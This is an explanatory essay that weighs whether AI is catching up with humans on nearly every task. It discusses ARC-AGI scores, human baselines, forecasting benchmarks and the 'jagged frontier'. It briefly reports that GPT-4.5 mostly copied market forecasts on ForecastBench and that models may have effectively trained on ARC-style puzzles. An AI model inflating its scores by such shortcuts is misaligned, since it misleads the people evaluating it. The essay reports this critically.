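# Whether AI is catching up with humans on nearly every task, and what a shrinking list of unsolved tasks would show

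## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), anyone could name ordinary tasks that people did well and machines did badly, such as recognising the objects in a photograph. Such tasks have become hard to find. AI systems keep learning to do things on earlier lists of what they could not do, and some forecasters conclude that AI will soon match people at nearly everything. The main rival view is that AI's abilities will stay uneven, at expert level on some tasks and weak on others that people find easy. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness.

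*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a February 2025 essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, gives a careful version of the claim. People used to beat machines easily at common-sense reasoning problems and the bar exam. The essay argues that by early 2025, objectively scored tasks that people still did better were becoming scarce, and that people's remaining advantages were mostly in areas that are hard to measure. It adds that this doesn't mean machines will soon be better than people at everything.

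A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player, human or machine, gets no instructions and must work out by trial what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that people could solve every game. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, all scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Results* then lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 at the start of September.

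That last figure depends on the setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest version of GPT-6 scores 62.7% when it can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even once machines could win. ARC Prize still does not call GPT-6 an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term it reserves for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of life.

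### Four different statements

Discussions of results like this one often run four statements together:

1. The list of tasks that people can do and AI cannot is shrinking.
2. AI has reached parity with people on most tasks.
3. AI is better than the best people at every task.
4. People are losing control of AI.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. Dated scores on a fixed test, such as those for ARC-AGI-3, are enough to show that an item has left the list. Parity means performing as well as a stated group of people on a stated task. "Parity on most tasks" is a claim about a proportion, so it needs some count of everything people do, because a list can lose a hundred entries and still have thousands left. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* points out that studies of AI at work concentrate on a few jobs, such as writing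 computer code, while people also work as therapists, advice nurses, salespeople and career coaches. Adding those jobs would still leave out physical work and everything people do without pay.

Superiority at every task is a much stronger claim, since a single counterexample refutes it. The evidence for it has to come from the tasks that AI does worst, not from averages. The claim also depends on what "better" means. *What Will Remain for People to Do* defines AGI as machines that can "perform all economically useful tasks more productively than human beings", and productivity depends on cost as well as quality. GPT-6's 99.9% run had caught up with humans on score but not on cost. The run cost about $19,000, which would be $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each win.

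Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Whether that happens depends on what people allow the systems to do, how well they can see what the systems are doing, and whether they can stop them. Tests of ability measure none of these things. The free chess program Stockfish would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player in history, but its skill has not led to any loss of control. Conversely, a system that cannot fold laundry might still be hard to shut down.

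### Tasks, benchmarks and agents

A task here is a piece of work whose result someone can judge. Tasks vary greatly in size. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* compares people and machines on multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, passing the bar exam and running a company, which contains thousands of smaller tasks. Splitting or merging entries changes the length of the list of unsolved tasks even when what AI can do stays the same.

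Researchers compare performance using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart, and researchers call it saturated. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in ARC Prize's series, ten entries in the results table, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have the same score, 98.5%. Two of them, GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also have the same date, yet GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%. Errors in a benchmark can also put a perfect score out of reach. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, have wrong answers in the key. Frontier models already score above 90% on MMLU, so part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from these errors.

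Some tasks are verifiable, which means a computer can check the result quickly and automatically, as when code must pass a set of tests. Automatic checking helps with training as well as measurement. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which ones it won. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on AI progress, contrasts this with law, where no system can write millions of arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good. So the tasks on which AI improves fastest are often those where its improvement is easiest to see, and a list of unsolved tasks of this kind will tend to shrink faster than the full range of human work that AI can't yet do.

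An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent's score measures the model together with the software around it. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 in a setup where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined. For longer jobs, researchers often use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is likely to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

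### Choosing the human baseline

Judging whether AI is "as good as a human" requires a human baseline, which is the score or working time of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The result can depend on which group is chosen.

ARC Prize's slogan that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person could beat them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. The foundation published results for 25 of the games, which add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, 2 of 14 players finished. The efficiency baseline is the median number of actions among players who finished a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck there. A model that reaches this baseline has done better than the ordinary tester, who did not always finish.

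Forecasting is the clearest case where the verdict depends on which people AI is compared with. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probability forecasts of future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date. Its scores are based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, on that question. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

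In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that AI models had overtaken the general public. The median public forecast had stood second on the leaderboard a year earlier and had fallen to 22nd. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, still led with 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. So AI was ahead of ordinary people and behind professionals on the same benchmark in the same month. (The model's score flattered it somewhat. On questions taken from prediction markets GPT-4.5 could see the market's own forecast, and it mostly copied it.)

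By July 2026 the comparison with professionals had also changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs, and teams of them beat individuals. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

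*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a newer comparison from the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids the problem of the old baseline. It matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Ranked individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Some of that is probably luck, since someone has to finish at the top of any contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted earlier in the year that only two of the ten best humans in one season's Metaculus tournament were in the top ten partway through the next. Allowing for luck, AI forecasters look better than the average person, level with a team of professionals, and perhaps still behind the few best individuals.

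The right comparison group depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but it sets far too low a bar for a claim that AI is superhuman. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that most adults outside Canada cannot name the leader of even one Canadian province, yet nobody would call a person superhuman for naming all ten. The essay reserves "superhuman" for performance that no person on earth could beat, even after careful preparation. Many researchers instead use whoever is easy to recruit, often graduate students or collaborators. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists this habit among the reasons headlines about AI and human ability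 contradict each other.

### Earlier lists, from Dreyfus to Go

People have listed what computers cannot do for about as long as there has been AI research. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI programme of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and he concluded that they had solved certain kinds of problem without learning anything about intelligence. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) attacked the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that a program could eventually reproduce any of them. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two. He thought progress on the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

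AI researchers were scathing. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Still, Dreyfus gave a reason why some tasks should stay on his list, which many later lists do not. Today's neural networks make him harder to judge, because they learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. One can read their success as a refutation, or as the arrival of the different sort of machine he said was necessary.

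Most people now picture AI progress the way the roboticist Hans Moravec described it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He compared human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is water rising over it. The lowlands had begun to flood half a century earlier, the water had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. The picture assumes, and the rival view denies, that the water level is the same for every ability and only the height of the ground determines when machines catch up.

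The heights are also open to question. Moravec argued in 1988 that machines find adult reasoning comparatively easy and a one-year-old's perception and movement very hard, an idea now known as Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* replies that nobody has tested this idea, and that it looks like a rule because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until neural networks made rapid gains on it around 2012.

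Chess was a widely watched early test of AI. Moravec charts the ratings of chess programs from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Go has too many possible moves for that approach, and no program beat a top player until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

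Kasparov thought he had met an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue. Its builders credited it only with stored games, carefully tuned scoring and speed, not with intelligence. Many AI researchers complain that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Moravec offered two explanations: a computer's stupidity at other tasks affects how people see it, and people who can see the small mechanical steps fail to see what the steps achieve together. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* suggests another, that the machine does the task differently from a person, as an aeroplane outruns a sprinter without "really running".

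The complaint is fair when critics change the standard after a machine has met it. It is less fair when a task turns out to require less than people had supposed. A machine that could play chess and do nothing else was good evidence that chess was such a task. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, well before any model came near a top score, that such a score would not prove AGI. None of the four statements mentions intelligence, so one can judge them without defining the word. The questions are whether AI is catching up on nearly every task and what would follow if it were.

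## The case that AI is catching up on nearly every task

People who expect AI to match humans at nearly everything argue mostly from its record. In outline, the argument goes:

1. AI keeps solving tasks that people had named as out of its reach.
2. The time between naming such a task and seeing AI solve it is getting shorter.
3. Human performance barely changes, so steady progress by AI is enough to close the gap.
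4. No broad class of mental task has held out for long.
5. So AI will probably solve the remaining tasks too, and soon.

Mathematics is the favourite example. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel traces the progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they solved hardly any high-school competition problems, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in early 2026 they were settling open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That autumn, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Sceptics could say that perhaps nobody had tried hard on the Erdős problems, but that objection is harder to make about a Millennium Prize problem.

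Patel's timeline is slightly oversimplified. Google DeepMind's specialised systems had already scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 Olympiad, a silver-medal standard, though experts had to translate the problems into formal language first and the systems ran for days. Margondai and colleagues report that a year later a Google model scored 35 points working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's problems, according to the news agency AFP. AI has made similar progress in programming contests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. These contests are good evidence because the problems are new to everyone, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

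CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the longest record of the shortening intervals. It charts AI scores against human ones on many benchmarks up to 2023. AI took until 2015 to reach human level on benchmarks from 1998, but took less and less time on later ones. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. Models passed the specialists within about a year. People haven't regained any ground, since the human baseline "does not improve at all". That supports the third premise, although AI is only certain to pass a fixed baseline if its progress doesn't level off below it.

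### The ARC puzzles

AI's fastest recorded gains are on the ARC-AGI tests, a series the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to test reasoning on problems that memory can't help with. Each puzzle in the first two tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be "colour in every closed shape". In the second test, ARC-AGI-2, the rules have more steps or depend on what a symbol means within the puzzle. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on the first test and about 300 on the second, according to the launch paper for the third, *ARC-AGI-3*.

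ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with the small games that ARC Prize tried out on the public in San Francisco. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones require combining what the earlier ones taught. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and checked that random button-pressing could not get past the later levels even in a million steps.

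| Test | Released | Early AI score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% standard setup, 100% adapted setup |

The 20% is the score of the winning entry in the first ARC competition. The 3.0% is the score of OpenAI's o3, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, treats anything below 5% as probable noise. The November scores are from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 human attempts at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles succeeded. At least one person could solve each puzzle, but human attempts succeeded much less often than the best models' attempts now do.

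The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ, as GPT-6's did in September, because only the adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports an even larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on the adapted one. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapted one is arguably closer to the position of a human player, who doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. Scores have climbed on the standard setup too, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, eight months after the test came out.

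Results like these have quickly made lists of AI's weaknesses outdated. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published in January, predicted that models would need new capabilities for the coming games, including exploration, planning and memory. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's low score on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous". Within two months, GPT-6 scored nearly perfectly on the adapted setup. Margondai and colleagues' review, also from July, counted ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages, based on scores from 2025. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on it that month, according to ARC Prize.

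It is unclear how much reasoning these scores reflect, because ARC Prize itself suspects that frontier models had, in effect, practised for the first two tests. A company can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. With enough of this training, the secret test puzzles will closely resemble ones the model has seen. As evidence, ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name ARC.

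Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 competition. The model is far smaller than a frontier model and can hardly have much general knowledge, yet it scored much higher than o3 did in 2025. The leaderboards use different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Still, some of the gap between 3% and 95.8% seems to come from getting better at this kind of puzzle in particular.

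ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this objection. Its designers rejected games that resembled each other. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The objection still partly applies, because companies can train models on large numbers of invented games. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, accepted that GPT-6's score was impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

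### Whether progress has sped up

The second premise can mean that AI solves new benchmarks sooner than it solved old ones, or that AI itself is improving faster. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests the latter with four measures. The first is Epoch AI's own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The second is the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR estimates from software tasks. The third combines several mathematics tests, and the fourth comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

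Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results only, then checked how well it predicted the later ones. This check matters because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of a speedup. This may be because companies have not focused their training on working under such tight limits. A real speedup would also be hard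 to detect, because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

This is good evidence that AI progress accelerated once, but weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating. A pair of straight lines would fit a field that found a better method and then advanced steadily at a new pace. However, several curves that keep bending upwards fitted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine the growth rate. More importantly for the claim about "nearly every task", Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their efforts and a computer can mark the answers. There may have been no such acceleration on tasks that can't be marked automatically.

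### Forecasters who guessed too low

Some people who follow AI closely have recently raised their forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), did so within two months. In January, the longest measured time horizon on software tasks was about five hours at a 50% success rate. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at roughly 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

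Cotra treated the 12 hours as a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated the human times instead of measuring them. She was more impressed that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people over eight hours, at least some of the time. Agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although the result was imperfect and the instructions were unusually exact.

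Experts don't always underestimate AI progress. A year earlier, Cotra overestimated it on nearly every benchmark she forecast for 2025. The March guess may also turn out too high. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The new set isn't directly comparable to the old one, but 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one.

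Patel's change of mind was larger. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's success at mathematics is only part of his reason. He also thinks AI research is similar work, in which persistence and wide knowledge help and an experiment shows whether an idea worked. If AI can do that work, it can speed up its own improvement. Patel cites two signs that this has begun. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

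This argument differs from the five premises and doesn't depend on the fourth. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that AI systems are "currently worse than humans at almost everything", and that GPT-6 can't do the job of his video editor. He expects faster research to produce broad ability later. His forecast therefore depends less on how many tasks AI has mastered so far and more on whether methods found by automated research carry over from one kind of task to another.

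### How good the induction is

A long run of solved tasks seems to be evidence that AI will solve the next one too. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how strong this kind of evidence is in an ideal case. Suppose that AI has the same unknown chance of solving each task on a list within some period, and that at the outset every value of that chance is equally likely. If AI has solved all of the first *n* tasks, the probability that it solves the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the probability that it solves all of the next *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

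After 20 successes out of 20, then, AI has a 21/22 chance (about 95%) of solving the next task, but only a 21/41 chance (51%) of solving all of the next 20. So even a perfect record is much stronger evidence that AI will solve nearly all the remaining tasks than that it will solve every one.

The real case is less favourable, because the tasks AI has solved are not a random sample of the list. Imagine a list of 100 tasks, 80 of which a computer can mark and 20 of which it can't. If AI has solved 75 of the 80 and none of the 20, that is good reason to expect it to solve the other five, but it gives almost no information about the 20. Someone who only counted the successes would expect AI to solve all 25 remaining tasks.

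According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. If that is right, the solved tasks were solvable because they met these conditions, which many unsolved tasks do not. AI's success on the bar exam would then be a poor guide to whether it can raise a child or run a company, two of the tasks that *Am I Stronger Yet?* listed as far out of reach in 2025.

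Past successes are a better guide to future progress if the methods behind them also work on the remaining tasks. Patel gives two examples of methods that proved useful beyond their original tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models then became useful in many other areas. Patel also says that GPT-3 and GPT-6 both have large gaps, but that GPT-6 is far better at basically everything. That would be surprising if progress stayed within the areas where companies trained hardest.

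Success at the ARC-AGI-3 games also counts against the idea that models can reason only where they already know a lot, because the games rely on very little outside knowledge. But it doesn't show that models can reason without clear feedback, since the games indicate when a level is won. Work such as managing a team provides no such signal when it is done well.

In February 2025, *Am I Stronger Yet?* described two ways AI progress could go, without settling which was right. Both are still possible. In the first, language models made a single leap in the kind of judgement that is hard to define, and companies have since applied that leap more cleverly and on a larger scale. Progress would then stall, perhaps for many years, at tasks that need deeper judgement. In the second, models' judgement keeps improving, and AI will learn to do those tasks too.

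The successes since then favour the second option somewhat, but most are in areas where a computer can mark the work. Outside those areas, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on building interactive 3D scenes, which human graders judge, and on planning and acting in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra leads both rankings. But these scores compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether AI is closing the gap with people.

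Mathematics has a similar problem. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, as opposed to proving things. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That is a good answer about how far AI can get by proof alone, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is catching up on every part of a mathematician's work. ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 and to focus it on tasks that require new ideas.

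### Forecasts that came late

One objection is that people have made confident predictions about AI before and been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. A decade later, radiologists still have jobs. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year, which did not happen. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three predictions for 2025, none of which had come true by mid-January 2026: that chatbots would become smarter than humans (Musk), that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce (Sam Altman of OpenAI), and that AI would be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year (Dario Amodei of Anthropic).

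Defenders of the argument can reply that a prediction can be late without being wrong. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz writes in *12 Predictions for 2026* that Waymo rides cost 31% more on average than Uber rides while demand keeps growing. Company leaders have an interest in making bold predictions, but the argument doesn't depend on those predictions. It is based on scores with known dates, several of which came sooner than informed people expected.

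The reply holds for the direction of progress but less well for the word "soon" in the conclusion, since a claim about the next three years is wrong if the change comes ten years late. Radiology also shows why forecasts about a skill should be kept separate from forecasts about an occupation. Hinton drew a conclusion about radiologists' jobs from AI's progress at reading scans, but a model can improve quickly at the skill while the occupation changes slowly.

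People who know the record well still disagree widely about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that a rapid burst of self-improvement will take AI past every human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the same chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation, a different milestone, is 2040. But he expects the list of unsolved tasks to keep shrinking in the meantime. By the end of 2027, he expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop.

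## The case that AI abilities will stay uneven

Most people who expect AI's abilities to stay uneven accept its record in mathematics and programming, but they doubt that success there reliably predicts success in the rest of human work. They expect AI to keep improving, with some abilities arriving years after others, and they think people will still do some important tasks better for a long time.

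### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. There was almost no rigorous field evidence at the time on how generative AI affected professionals' performance, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The researchers, among them Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, pictured AI's abilities as a territory with an irregular border, because two tasks can seem equally hard to a person when one is within AI's abilities and the other is beyond them.

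In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested this on 758 consultants. Each consultant did a practice task alone, then was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. About half planned the launch of a new shoe, in 18 steps that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other half had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to settle the question, but details in interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted everything in.

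On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. On the brand task, 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the training. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

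GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023 is now several generations old, so these percentages are out of date. The experiment also can't show how much of a consultant's work lay beyond the frontier, because the researchers looked for a task that did and used only one. And it measured what people did with AI, including trusting it too much, rather than what AI could do alone. The idea has lasted better than the percentages, and in November 2026 OpenAI used the phrase in the subtitle of *Research acceleration* to describe the uneven performance of its own coding agents.

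### Toner's argument

Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the fullest argument that the unevenness will last. Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Her examples involve models that companies have since replaced. Models that correctly answered around half of the graduate-level questions in GPQA struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, Claude stocked and priced the goods, but it did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

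Such failures would not matter much if they were about to disappear, and Toner describes two common reasons to think they are. One is that companies will soon sell a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do any job a human can do from home. The other is that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. She accepts that the people who say this might be right, but she objects that they follow a trend to its end point and ignore what happens on the way. If AI gets very good at some things years before others, the order will determine which workers lose out first, who gains power, and whether defences against AI-enabled attacks arrive before the attacks.

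Toner says her claim is consistent with AI becoming better than people at most or all things in the long run, and with great disruption in the short run. So neither a new AI success nor AI passing people at everything in 2060 would refute it. It would be refuted if the weak areas caught up quickly, before the strong ones had time to change much.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put numbers on this. The team, from Google DeepMind, starts from a list of abilities and a human baseline for each. For every task it calculates how far the model is from the human average, in units of the spread among people:

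z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group. The team caps each value, for example at 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't dominate the results. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J. J is 0 if the model has the same z on every task.

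Morris and colleagues give an example using the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition. AIME contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

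The newer model is better on both tests and less jagged, because it gained most where it was weakest. But part of the fall in J comes from the tests, since no score can exceed 100%. A model with full marks on both would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57, giving a J of 0.47, so it would count as somewhat jagged despite making no mistakes. As models approach full marks, J moves towards 0.47 regardless of how their abilities elsewhere are changing.

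The result also depends on the list of abilities. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list: ten or twenty broad cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the tasks people use AI for. Lists of practical skills can be very long and therefore hard to test. ESCO, a European classification, has about 14,000 entries. But a shorter list can hide weaknesses within a category.

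The team expects AI to stay jagged, but this is a judgement, since it leaves the measurement of real models to later research. The only trend it calculates, from two tests and two models, is towards less jaggedness. It also acknowledges that jaggedness may be temporary if a sufficiently advanced AI can teach itself whatever it lacks.

More generally, we should expect some jaggedness because machines learn in a different way from people, and from different material. Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness against human abilities, which are themselves uneven. There is no particular reason for a machine to have the same strengths and weaknesses, so it would be a coincidence if it caught up with people on everything at about the same time. AI will probably catch up at different times on different tasks, but we can't infer from this whether those times will be spread over two years or thirty.

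### Training favours what a computer can check

How long the delay lasts depends on its causes. The most familiar cause is that training works best where a program can mark the answers. Toner contrasts mathematics and code with business strategy, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was good, and with arranging summer camps, which involves weighing friends, dates and reviews for several children at once. Arranging camps isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that scores the result.

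*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) turns this into a mathematical theory. It treats training as a limited amount of change to the model, so a company that directs more of it to some abilities leaves less for others. The paper proves that if training stays concentrated in this way, the gains must differ by at least a certain amount. More training towards the same narrow goal need not even them out. However, the theory predicts that a company can revive a neglected ability by training for it directly, so the unevenness would last as long as companies keep the same priorities.

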